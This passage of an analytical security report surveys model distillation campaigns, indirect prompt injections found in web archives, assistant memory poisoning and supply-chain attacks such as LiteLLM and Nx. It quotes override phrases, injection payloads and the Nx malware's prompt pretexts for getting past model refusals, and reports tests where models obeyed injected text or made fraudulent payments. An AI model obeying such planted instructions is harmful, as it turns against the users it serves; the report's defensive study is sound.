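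The remaining two companies in the September report are SenseTime and MiniMax. SenseTime bought logs of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Anthropic says that MiniMax used a shell company to run a service reselling access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and infers that the service was meant to collect conversations. Lawfare describes such logs as a by-product of the grey market in AI access. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) points out that they are hard for a provider to protect. By the time a lab buys the conversations, the resale service's customers have already had them for ordinary reasons.

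### Comparison with academic model extraction

These campaigns have the same basic goal as academic model extraction and much the same black-box access, but they differ mainly in method. Researchers usually try to copy a model with as few queries as possible. If a credit-scoring model multiplies 20 inputs by 20 weights, adds a constant and reports the exact total, it has 21 unknown numbers, so 21 well-chosen queries are enough to solve for all of them. With more complicated models, researchers may train a rough copy and choose each new query where the copy's predictions are least certain.

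A commercial language model has far too many weights for the first approach, and it returns text rather than exact totals. The companies Anthropic accuses instead collected an enormous number of answers to copy its behaviour on useful tasks. They chose their questions carefully. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. But saving queries was apparently not a priority, since Anthropic's research found that distillation could bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

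Stolen cards, stolen keys and shared subscriptions make queries cheap, so the main constraint on attackers was the risk of getting caught. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. A busy coding agent could plausibly make that many, so a limit on each account would do little to stop the campaign. Anthropic instead looks for links between accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and many similar prompts about one skill.

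The copiers have adapted to these defences. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes software that switches to another route when a provider blocks one, and quality checks that look for deliberately degraded answers. The agencies nevertheless recommend that providers subtly alter their responses to suspected copiers. A customer wrongly suspected of copying could then get worse answers without knowing why.

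Testing a product with one account and a query-efficient algorithm checks for a different attack from the ones providers see in their logs. This test might still make sense for a small, specialised model. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that a competitor could try to copy a custom model for financial analysis, and such a model may be simple enough for academic methods like this to work.

### Attribution and the interests behind it

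Anthropic says it identified the labs with high confidence. Its February post cites network addresses, request metadata, infrastructure, and in some cases confirmation from other companies. Anthropic says it traced metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says the timing of MiniMax's campaign matched MiniMax's published product plans. These are good kinds of evidence, but Anthropic has published its conclusions without the underlying records, so outsiders can't check for mistakes.

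Providers can misidentify the customer because several labs use the same resellers. Anthropic found that some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An account or network address may therefore identify only the reseller, and the provider has to identify the customer from the content of the requests. SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, so its requests would let Anthropic see much more of the process than the questions and answers alone.

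The advisory from the three US agencies provides some support, but it is unclear how independent it is. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun, and says the Chinese government was probably aware. Its entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot list models and skills without describing the underlying evidence. The dates as written also don't fit together. The advisory says DeepSeek collected data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but those models came out in December 2024 and January 2025. Its list of copied models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which OpenAI and Anthropic released after that period, in August and September 2025. DeepSeek's later model updates might explain some of this.

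The accused companies have said little. TechInformed reported in February that none of the first three companies accused had responded publicly. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba in a letter to US lawmakers. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who said that distillation was common across the industry and that Anthropic wanted to hold back China's progress. Three months later, Anthropic named SenseTime itself. By September, China was threatening countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its AI models, according to Martindale.

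Anthropic competes with these companies and supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. In its February post, it argues that the companies' rapid progress depended significantly on copied capabilities, and so is not evidence that the restrictions have failed. Just Security makes a related argument, that distillation helps China narrow a gap that America maintains partly through its much larger computing capacity. The agencies go further and call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

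This claim about the effect of copying is the most politically useful, and it has the weakest evidence. Provider logs can show how many answers a lab received, but not how good its model would have been without them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) likewise notes that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. It would be reasonable to accept that large-scale copying took place but remain unsure how much it helped.

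### Where training on outputs becomes an attack

Distillation by itself is a normal technique. AI companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and Google sells tools for it. Both Google and Anthropic object to people doing it without permission, but that covers very different behaviour:

- A paying customer trains a model on the answers, against the terms of service. The access is genuine, and the dispute is mainly about a contract.
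- A lab opens accounts with false identities, stolen cards or stolen keys. This is fraud whatever the lab does with the answers.
- A lab tricks a model into revealing reasoning that the provider deliberately hides. This defeats a protection in the product, much as a jailbreak does.
- A lab buys old conversations from a reseller. It may never contact the provider's systems, although the reseller may have broken the rules to get the conversations.

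The first three would count as attacks under the broad security definition, which includes unauthorised use, but only the second and third involve deception. Google's reports of extraction by companies and researchers around the world may include many cases of the first kind. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b. Training on that model's outputs would not normally be an attack, because OpenAI released it for anyone to download under a licence that permits such reuse.

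The same companies have faced similar complaints about their own training data. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's accusations alongside its $1.5 billion settlement with authors, who alleged that it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries. The settlement makes it harder to argue that taking text without permission is an attack when one company does it and ordinary training when another does, though it has no bearing on whether the Chinese labs used fake accounts. For a threat assessment, it is more useful to record how the copier got access and which protections it defeated.

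## Prompt injections found by crawling the web

During 2026, several groups searched the web for the text of indirect prompt injections. This method can find an injection before any agent reads it, which may be years after it was put on a page. A provider's logs show an injection only after it has reached a model, and a decoy server records only the people who connect to it. Most of the instructions the groups found came from the sites' own operators, who wanted to annoy, block or influence AI systems. A few came from criminals, but none of the studies names a victim.

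### From a web archive to a confirmed injection

The two largest searches, by Google and by Khodayari and three co-authors, both came out in April 2026. Both used Common Crawl, a public archive that copies two to three billion web pages a month, and both followed roughly the same steps:

1. Get the pages. Khodayari's team took about half of the October 2025 archive, which came to 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts. (A host is roughly one website.)
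2. Match phrases. The team collected known injection phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", and swapped in other verbs and nouns until they had 3,963. An algorithm can check a page for all of them in a single pass, which costs far less than having a language model read a billion pages.
3. Classify the matches. Google had Gemini judge what the text was for and whether it looked out of place in the document. Khodayari's team grouped matches that had the same wording, surroundings and position on the page, so that one decision could cover a whole group.
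4. Review by hand. People checked whether the text worked as an instruction to a machine or only quoted or explained one.

Khodayari's team point out that the language model used for the third step has to read the injections, so it might follow one.

Most matches are false because people who write about prompt injection quote the same phrases. Google found that research papers, educational blog posts and security articles made up the majority of its early detections. In the Common Crawl data that Khodayari's team used, 12,075 of the 27,860 matches were confirmed as injections, on 285 of the 999 flagged hosts. The phrase list wrongly flagged only about one host in 35,000, but real injections were even rarer, at about one host in 87,000, so 714 of the flagged hosts (71%) were false alarms. A company that blocks pages containing these phrases will probably block more security articles than attacks.

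The reviewers did not judge every confirmed case individually. About half of the cases were in HTTP headers, the lines of technical information that a server sends with a page and that browsers don't display. Khodayari's team counted every header match as real, reasoning that nobody writes a tutorial in a header. That seems a safe way to decide whether the text is an instruction, but it can't be used to tell whether the writer was serious.

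### Who writes the instructions

Khodayari's team confirmed 15,387 injections, including 3,312 from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. The Censys and Shodan cases add variety, but the researchers found them by searching for specific phrases, so only the Common Crawl figure of 285 hosts can indicate how common injections are.

In the Common Crawl data, site operators placed 80.6% of the injections on their own sites. Another 17.6% were in material that outsiders write and a platform hosts, such as job advertisements and marketplace listings. Only 1.8%, or 220 injections, were in comments and other user posts. These are the closest match to the support-agent example, in which an outsider plants text on the courier's page.

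The wording is very repetitive. The team sorted the injections into 363 templates, and 54 of them covered 95% of all cases. One template, which tells the model to repeat a fixed string forever, was on 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts in the combined data. A header called X-LLM was on 1,017 hosts, so these are probably the same sites, and one operator or one piece of software may account for half of the hosts. Other templates were on hundreds of pages of a single site. Counts of pages or hosts are therefore a poor measure of how many people are placing injections.

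The team also labelled each injection by its apparent purpose. Some have more than one label.

| Purpose | Injections | Hosts | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 | Return random numbers |
| Protect data | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not train on this content |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 245 | Include a particular phrase in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the current task and do another |
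| Manipulate reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Write only a positive review |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 | Reveal the system's hidden instructions |

Khodayari's team classify disruption as "offensive" and data protection as "defensive", but with only 2,042 hosts, at least 1,617 must have both labels. In one example, the writer asks the model for random numbers and then declares that anyone who trains on the site gives up their intellectual property, probably to punish a scraper. The "offensive" label therefore describes what the text would do to an AI system and is a poor guide to how many of the writers are adversaries.

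Some injections are defensive. Employers add a line to a job advertisement telling an AI to begin its application with a phrase that reveals an AI wrote it. Another injection tells a visiting agent to request a certain page and include its model's name and the answer to a sum, which shows the site's operator that the visitor is a language model and which one. Applicants also try to influence employers' AI systems. The team found 48 injections promoting job candidates, including one that requests a perfect score for the candidate and a five-point deduction for everyone else.

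The requests that would do the most damage are rare. The team found 157 requests to run a command, for instance to delete files or database tables, and 13 requests for secrets or hidden instructions. Several of these are hard to take seriously, such as a request for a complete copy of the agent's prompt data and a limerick about cheese.

### Google's scan and the 32% rise

Google sorted its findings into similar groups. Some were pranks, such as an invisible instruction to change the assistant's tone. Others were requests to add useful context to a summary. Some businesses asked AI assistants to promote them over competitors, and Google thought an automated search-marketing tool had written one of the longer requests. Other site owners tried to keep AI agents away. One directed agents to a page that never finishes loading, which would waste the agents' time and computing resources.

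Google called two further groups malicious: attempts to steal data and attempts to destroy it. The destructive prompts told an assistant to delete all files on its user's computer. Google thought these were unlikely to work and most of their authors were experimenting or joking, as with the data-theft prompt discussed earlier.

Google repeated the scan on several editions of the archive and found that the malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it did not publish the counts. A rise from 25 pages to 33 could easily be due to chance, because random variation in the difference would be about √(25 + 33), or roughly 8. A rise from 2,500 to 3,300 would be very unlikely to be due to chance if the pages were independent of each other. But Khodayari's team found one template on 540 pages of a single site, so the pages may not be independent, and one such site entering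 or leaving the archive could change the total considerably.

The rise also applies only to the malicious group, which includes jokes. Most injections of all kinds are not new. Khodayari's team looked up earlier copies of their pages, and 66% of those with a copy from a year before already contained an injection. More people are probably writing instructions meant to destroy or steal, but the 32% figure doesn't measure how fast attacks are growing.

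### Similar pages, stronger words

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, describes prompt injection on the web as "actively weaponized". Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, a security company that sells web filtering, and its data come from the company's own detection systems.

Its best evidence is a scam page that advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Hidden text on the page told any AI system reviewing the advertisement to approve it because a compliance team had already checked it. The page contained 24 separate attempts. Some used invisible text or lookalike letters, some repeated the message in several languages, and some stayed encoded until the browser had been running for a while, so an early scan would miss them.

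The scammer has an obvious motive, so this is much better evidence of an adversary than a request for random numbers. It is still only evidence of an attempt, as Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against an ad-checking system in use. As in academic evasion attacks, the scammer wants an automated reviewer to misjudge the page, but does not seem to have optimised the attack. The scammer labelled the techniques in the page's code, starting with a "basic injection", as if working through a list, and there is no sign that a reviewer's answers guided the choice.

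Unit 42's twelve other examples are more mixed. Unit 42 rates severity by what would happen if an agent obeyed the injected text, so a hidden line on a small website telling an AI to delete its database counts as "critical". Google's researchers saw similar text and suspected most of it was pranks. The most common intent in Unit 42's data was also harmless, with 28.6% of cases asking for irrelevant output, such as a recipe for flan. Data destruction accounted for 14.2% and getting past content moderation for 9.5%. Unit 42 gives no totals, so 9.5% could mean two cases out of 21 or 200 out of about 2,100.

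Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten examples that the security company Forcepoint found by searching for four phrases. At least one, a hidden instruction to send $5,000 through PayPal, was already in Unit 42's list. Another tells the AI to send users to the site and then stop, in wording close to a template that Khodayari's team found 1,262 times on one host. The reports therefore describe some of the same pages.

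Several of the ten look more like jokes or puzzles than serious attacks, though Sewani reads nearly all of them as serious. One instructs the AI to write a poem about corn, and another instructs it to add the word "cows" to the summary. The example Sewani calls the most technically sophisticated is labelled "AI funnies" in the page's code. The one Sewani classes as theft of a secret key also tells the AI not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a capture-the-flag contest. The page's author may only have wanted to stop people solving the puzzle with a chatbot.

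| Source | Where the researchers looked | Published examples or counts | Deployed agent seen obeying? | Their description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari | Half of one monthly archive, plus two server search engines | 15,387 injections | No | "not yet a dominant threat" |
| Google | Several monthly archives | Examples and one growth rate | No | "limited sophistication" |
| Unit 42 | Its own detection systems | 13 cases and percentages | No | "actively weaponized" |
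| Sewani | Forcepoint's detection systems | 10 cases | No | "actively weaponized" |

The sources differ less in their data than in how they describe it. Unit 42 probably sees a larger share of criminal pages than an archive contains, since its products exist to catch them, and the ad-review scam adds to the evidence. But nobody in the table recorded an agent in use following one of these instructions. Sewani writes that in every case "a real-world action executes", and Forcepoint later called the ten examples "working attacks", but the evidence Sewani published is only the text on the pages, which doesn't support either description.

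The sources also interpret repeated wording differently. Sewani takes shared templates as a sign of organised tools. Khodayari's team found far more repetition but write that their data do not show coordination. Website owners often copy each other's code and jokes, so repetition alone is weak evidence of an organised group.

### Companies that write to an assistant's memory

The clearest commercial use of prompt injection came from email traffic. Many assistants can save facts about a user and apply them in later conversations. Microsoft (2026) spent 60 days reviewing links to AI assistants in emails and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to plant advertising in this memory. The trick works as follows:

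1. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on an article.
2. The button is a link that opens the reader's own assistant with a message already filled in.
3. The message asks for a summary, and also asks the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.
4. If the assistant saves this, it may favour the company when the user asks for advice weeks later.

Unlike text hidden in a web page, this request arrives as if the user had typed it, so an assistant that distrusts web pages may still trust it. It is closer in form to a direct injection, except that the person who sends it doesn't know what it contains.

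Microsoft writes that every case involved a real business, with no hackers or scammers. The companies worked in finance, health, law and other fields, and one sold security products. Free software for building such buttons was available, and its makers marketed it as a way to "build presence in AI memory". These cases are perhaps the best evidence in any of these studies that people outside research routinely use prompt injection for profit. Whether they count as attacks depends on how much consent matters. The companies alter somebody else's assistant without clearly asking, but usually with the same aim as search-engine marketing.

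The evidence that companies attempted memory poisoning is stronger than the evidence that it worked. Microsoft showed an example of a planted memory, using an invented website, and says that results varied between assistants and over time. In several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in Copilot, its own assistant. It doesn't say how many users clicked the buttons or received worse advice. MITRE's July 2026 catalogue still labelled memory poisoning "Demonstrated", five months after Microsoft described 31 companies attempting it.

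Researchers have designed subtler versions. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) divides memory poisoning into six classes, and the companies' requests resemble the simplest, an explicit command to remember something. In a subtler attack, the agent saves a false permission, such as an exemption from a login check, only after the user answers "yes" to an ordinary question. Microsoft's published examples include nothing like this, and marketing departments have little need for it if a plain request sometimes works.

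### How often models obey

Khodayari's team tested whether the injections they had found worked. They chose 100 different prompts and gave the pages containing them to 13 models in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. They always asked the model to summarise the page, and people read every answer.

| What the model received | Followed the injection | Gave no usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with the page's code removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
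| The page's code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| A structured snapshot of the page as displayed | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| The server's full response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The smallest models followed 8% of the injections in plain text, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. The team's explanation is that the page's code shows a model which text is hidden, while in plain text a hidden instruction appears next to ordinary sentences and looks just as legitimate.

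Many models couldn't obey the injected instructions in the longer formats because the pages were too long for them to produce an answer, but this explains only a little of the difference. Among trials that produced a usable answer, models obeyed about 1.4% of the time when given the page's code and 0.3% when given the full response, still well below the 4% for plain text.

The plain-text figure may be too low. For *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) published a fake council page about bin collections that contained six instructions for AI assistants. Converting the page to text removed two of them, one in a code comment and one in an image description. The other four came through as normal text, including one written in white on a white background. Headers are not part of a page's text either. If conversion had removed half of the 100 prompts in the larger study, the 3.9% rate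 across all trials would mean that models followed nearly 8% of the injections they received. The published rates do not distinguish injections that were removed from those that models received but did not follow.

In six trials, a model warned about the hidden instruction but still followed it. The user's request also affects whether a model follows an injection. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, put instructions in the headers of test pages and had three Claude models visit them. The models ignored the instructions by default, but obeyed in seven of nine runs when the user had told them to follow the site's directions.

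These low rates are for mostly low-effort injections. Andrews cites Anthropic's 2025 tests of a Claude browser agent, in which attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without added protections and 11.2% with them. Those tests used a different agent and different tasks, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but it would be risky to use the results for pranks to estimate how an agent would handle a determined attacker. The trials by Khodayari's team also ended once the model had written its summary, so they did not test whether an agent with an email or payment tool would go on to act.

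### What a phrase search cannot find

Google's conclusion that attackers show limited sophistication depends heavily on its search method, because a list of well-known phrases finds only attackers who use those phrases. Khodayari's team report that 99% of the injections they found tell the model to abandon its task, but many of the phrases on their list were instructions to do that. The email in the EchoLeak demonstration read like ordinary business correspondence and would probably have matched none of the phrases. If a phrase list catches 90% of crude injections and 1% of those in natural prose, about 99% of the injections it finds will be crude even when both kinds are equally common. Khodayari's team describe their count as a lower bound and note that the search misses disguised text, other languages and instructions inside images.

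Google's strongest negative finding concerns prompts for stealing data that security researchers published in 2025. Google could search for their wording, and it did not find significant use of them. This is fairly good evidence that attackers had not copied those prompts onto public web pages in large numbers, but it doesn't cover attackers who reworded them.

Attackers may also have little reason to use public pages. Someone who wants a particular company's documents can email the company, as in EchoLeak, without waiting for its agent to find a website. Common Crawl contains no private email or internal documents and very little social media, and Google has reserved social media for a separate study. What is known about these channels comes from scattered cases:

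- Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, describes hidden white text in a US court filing.
- Unit 42 lists earlier reports of hidden requests in CVs and in academic papers whose authors wanted favourable reviews.
- Keane (2026), in *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, classified 137,014 items from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and counted about 10% as injections. A smaller, earlier sample gave a higher rate, which Keane attributes to sampling bias involving a single agent.
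- Gibney, in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, hid instructions in emails and got a summarising tool to follow them, but this was a laboratory exercise on a tool without safeguards.

Even if Keane's method overcounts considerably, its rate of one item in ten is far higher than the rate in Common Crawl, where about one page in 124,000 contained a confirmed injection. How often an agent encounters injections seems to depend mostly on where it reads, so a rate from the open web is a poor estimate for an agent that works in an inbox or a forum.

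A website can also show an injection only to AI agents and give a clean page to everyone else, including the archive's crawler. Nobody has measured how often this happens. Sites can do the first step, which is to classify visitors as AI bots. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether they had classified the visitor this way, and 136 of them had.

### Later scans and the search for victims

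Andrews published the most recent of these scans in October 2026 for Signals Corps, which sells security for AI agents. The scan covered the headers of 217 million responses, a tenth of the September archive. Nearly 8,000 sites sent a header meant for AI systems, but most of these headers pointed to a file with guidance for language models or to another resource. Thirty sites sent injections, 22 of which were pranks. A second Signals Corps scan examined the guidance files of 113,457 sites and found two injection attempts. A year after the archive that Khodayari's team used, most injections found in these channels were still jokes, although a serious attacker is unlikely to start with headers.

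Evidence that criminals use these attacks has become stronger. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found. In both, the attackers manipulated search results so that agents would be more likely to reach their pages. In one campaign, they published fake documentation for a programming library, with text telling coding agents that they needed a $3 licence key to fix an error and giving steps for paying the attackers in cryptocurrency. In the other, they copied the site of a cryptocurrency portfolio service and instructed agents to treat the copy as the authoritative site.

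Zscaler ran its own agent on these pages with 26 models, and four made the fraudulent payment. In a separate test, two models rated the copied site as legitimate, but neither did when it could compare the copy with the real site. The $3 page is a better example of an attack than almost anything in the archives, because it has a plausible story, a way to attract agents and a way to collect money. It uses no mathematics and resembles an ordinary online scam. The same site also tried to cheat human developers.

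*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for injecting instructions into AI agents. This suggests growing interest, but it doesn't show that criminals have stolen anything with these tools.

None of the studies by Google, Khodayari's team, Unit 42, Forcepoint and Microsoft identifies a person or company that lost money or data, and neither do Zscaler's findings, as Mascellino reports them. Anthropic's account of the group that used prompt injection to steal an AI vendor's keys remains better evidence of harm. It came from a provider's logs, and an archive of web pages can't supply that kind of evidence. Even a record of payments to the $3 scammers wouldn't show whether AI agents had paid them, because the scammers were also trying to cheat people. An investigator would need the logs of an agent that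 paid.

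## Compromised packages, models and agent add-ons

In a supply-chain attack on AI software, someone compromises a package, model file or add-on that the victim will install. These attacks have had thousands of victims, some known by name, whereas the web searches found thousands of injections but no victims. The evidence for supply-chain attacks is also better, because investigators can take the malicious file apart and sometimes recover the stolen data. Most of the known damage came from ordinary password-stealing malware. Some attackers also relied on a language model following their instructions, but this often failed, and nobody has counted the losses where it may have worked.

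### Why attackers target what builders install

People who build AI products install a lot of software written by strangers. The shop's support agent might use a framework for building agents, a gateway for reaching models, and connectors for email and refunds. Installing each of these also installs other packages automatically. An attacker who gets malicious code into any of this software doesn't need to know that the shop exists, because the shop's own installer fetches the code and runs it with the shop's permissions.

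The machines that developers use are also valuable targets. Gateways hold many keys, and build pipelines, the automated systems that test and publish a company's software, often hold the passwords for publishing new versions. One theft can therefore give an attacker the access needed for the next attack. Coding agents add to the exposure because they install packages themselves. Fortune (2025) quotes an employee of the security company Snyk who thinks this puts users at much greater risk from malicious packages. The same article describes an Ethereum developer who lost the contents of his cryptocurrency wallet to a malicious extension for the AI coding tool Cursor, though it notes that any malicious software could have done this.

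Both criminals and states use this route. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon attributes a surge in attacks on open-source packages to a North Korean group. The weaknesses are usually ordinary. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* lists recurring causes that include long-lived passwords and a GitHub setting that lets a stranger's proposed change run with the project's permissions.

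The table shows which of the main incidents depended on a model obeying text.

| Incident | What the attacker compromised | Part that needed a model to obey | Did that part work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March and October 2026 | Python package; in October also container images | None | Not applicable |
| Nx, August 2025 | JavaScript build tools | Finding valuable files on the victim's computer | In about a quarter of attempts |
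| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Coding extension | Deleting files and cloud resources | No, because of a coding error |
| OpenClaw skills, early 2026 | Agent add-ons | Possibly, installing the malware | Unknown |
| skills.sh, reported August 2026 | Agent add-ons | Collecting and sending passwords and keys | Unknown |
| Hugging Face, 2024 and 2025 | Model files | None | Not applicable |

### LiteLLM in March

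The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, an open-source scanner that looks for known flaws in software. LiteLLM's build pipeline ran Trivy, which a criminal group called TeamPCP had compromised. Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, name three weaknesses that combined in the attack (*Security Townhall Updates*, 2026). LiteLLM had not set its pipeline to use a specific version of Trivy, so the pipeline fetched the malicious one. Every step of the pipeline shared one environment, so the scanner could read the passwords for publishing releases that were stored there. Those passwords were also long-lived. On 24 March 2026, the attackers used the stolen passwords to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to the Python Package Index (PyPI).

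In both versions, the malware ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway. According to HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), the second version added a file that Python runs whenever it starts, even for an unrelated program. The malware collected login keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and anything stored in environment variables, where many programs keep their keys for AI services. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) adds that the malware spread to Kubernetes clusters, the groups of machines that many companies use to run their services.

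The start-up file also led to the attack's discovery. According to Integrity360, the malware accidentally launched more and more copies of itself until it crashed a machine at FutureSearch. Presumably each copy started Python, which ran the file again. If the attackers had programmed it more carefully, they might have stayed hidden for much longer.

Public accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. In Integrity360's timeline, FutureSearch discovered the malware at 11:48 and PyPI blocked downloads at 13:38, almost three hours after the first upload. The longer figure is more plausible, since the 40 minutes would have ended before FutureSearch found the malware. LiteLLM's advice to users is also more cautious than its 40-minute figure, because it covers anyone who installed the package before 16:00.

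The scale of the theft became public only in August. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reports the security company CloudSEK's count of more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 build pipelines, with Cisco, Samsung and the London Stock Exchange Group among the victims. That is about 174 pipelines per organisation, so the figure may count individual runs rather than separate systems. A second company, Hudson Rock, examined a 195-terabyte file of stolen material. Some of the stolen credentials may also have come from other companies that ran the compromised Trivy. But the harm was real, since Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, tested some of the keys nearly five months after the attack and found that they still worked, although the organisation concerned insisted it had replaced them.

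### LiteLLM in October, and Microsoft's agent framework

LiteLLM's second compromise began with an AI product, but again no model misbehaved. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, and The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) give the sequence:

1. On 27 May, LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to its Agent Platform, a tool for running coding agents. Staff noticed and removed the file, but never cancelled the key.
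2. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the platform. Its agents needed a GitHub token to propose code changes, and the attacker took that token.
3. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had no limits on its permissions. With it, the attacker stole tokens from two engineers.
4. On 21 October, the attacker pointed the release process at a lookalike copy of the code, started a release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's.

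Approval normally required an account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed that rule earlier the same week to publish fixes faster.

The malicious version was on PyPI for about an hour and three quarters. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) lists cloud credentials, developers' passwords and AI provider keys among the malicious version's targets. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) describes a backdoor that ran each time Python started. In March, users of LiteLLM's official container image (a ready-made copy of the gateway and everything it needs) were safe because the image specified exact versions of its components. In October, the attacker also published malicious images, which LiteLLM took about two and a half hours to remove or replace.

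A month later, attackers hijacked Microsoft's official package for building agents. *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that they published two malicious versions in roughly half an hour. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* reports that this malware also ran every time Python started and looked for credentials for Microsoft's cloud and GitHub's build system.

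In all three attacks, the software was worth compromising because of its connection with AI, but the technique did not depend on that connection, and the same malware would have worked in a charting package.

### Nx and the victim's own AI tools

The attack on Nx, a set of JavaScript build tools installed about six million times a week, did use language models. Strumpflohner (2025), in *S1ngularity*, explains that the attacker began by proposing a change to the project with system commands in the title. An automated check inserted the title into a script without making it safe, and the script ran with the project's own permissions. This gave the attacker control of the repository and then the token for publishing to npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The malicious versions were available for four hours from the evening of 26 August 2025.

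The malware ran as soon as someone installed the package. Conventional code collected GitHub and npm tokens and environment variables, then posted them in a new public repository on the victim's GitHub account. The malware also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the tool with the usual permission checks turned off and prompted it to search the computer and write a list of interesting files. Conventional code then uploaded the files on the list.

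Two security companies examined the leaked data and reached similar conclusions about the AI part. GitGuardian (2025) found that the malware had targeted AI tools on 366 systems, and that on only 95 of them (26%) did the tool write the list. In Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, the AI part succeeded in under a quarter of cases. Wiz found losses at each stage:

- About half of the victims had no AI tool. GitGuardian put this at two thirds.
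- Some tools were installed but didn't work, for instance because the account had run out of credit.
- Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and Gemini refused less often.
- Gemini's default restriction to the project folder stopped almost a quarter of its searches.
- Many searches covered only Nx's own folder, so the malware uploaded 14 or 15 harmless files.

Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct working secrets in more than 20,000 files that the malware uploaded this way. The whole attack leaked over 2,000 verified secrets, so the AI part contributed at most about one in 20, assuming the two counts cover the same victims. The attackers also used GitHub tokens stolen by the conventional part to make private repositories public, at least 6,700 by Wiz's count and 10,767 by GitGuardian's.

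McCarty (2025), in *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack*, found that the attacker published four versions of the prompt within about two hours. He ran each version on his own Mac.

| How the attacker presented the task | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| A search for cryptocurrency wallets and keys | Refused every time | Worked every time, with 37,810 files listed |
| An authorised security test | Listed 181,071 files | Nothing in one run, about 408,000 files in another |
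| A general file search | Worked in 2 of 10 runs | Failed every time |
| A file search with exclusions and a time limit | Listed 89 files | Mostly failed |

Most of the 181,071 files that the second prompt listed were probably worthless to the attacker, because the prompt covered almost any text file. McCarty's result for that prompt conflicts with Wiz's data from victims' machines, where mentioning penetration testing led to refusals. Wiz's data are better evidence of how often the prompts worked, because models answer differently from one run to the next and McCarty tried some of the prompts only a few times on one computer.

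Each version looks like a person's attempt to fix the previous one, with no sign of an automated search. The attacker could have compared the versions, because the stolen files were public and different versions used different repository names. McCarty suspects the attacker planned little and was testing on real victims. This method is much closer to the hand-written pretexts in providers' logs than to optimised jailbreaks.

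### Amazon Q

Six weeks before the Nx attack, an attacker tried something similar with Amazon Q's extension for VS Code, a widely used code editor. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the entry point to a GitHub token in the build configuration with more permissions than it should have had. The attacker used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and Amazon's release process automatically included that code. Red Hot Cyber dates the change to 13 July 2025 and the release to 17 July. The extension had more than 950,000 installs in total, but that isn't the number of people who received the malicious version.

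The added code was meant to start Amazon Q's command-line agent with instructions to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217* says the code ran when the editor loaded the extension, but a syntax error kept it from successfully calling the agent. No model received the instructions, so the incident doesn't show whether one would have followed them.

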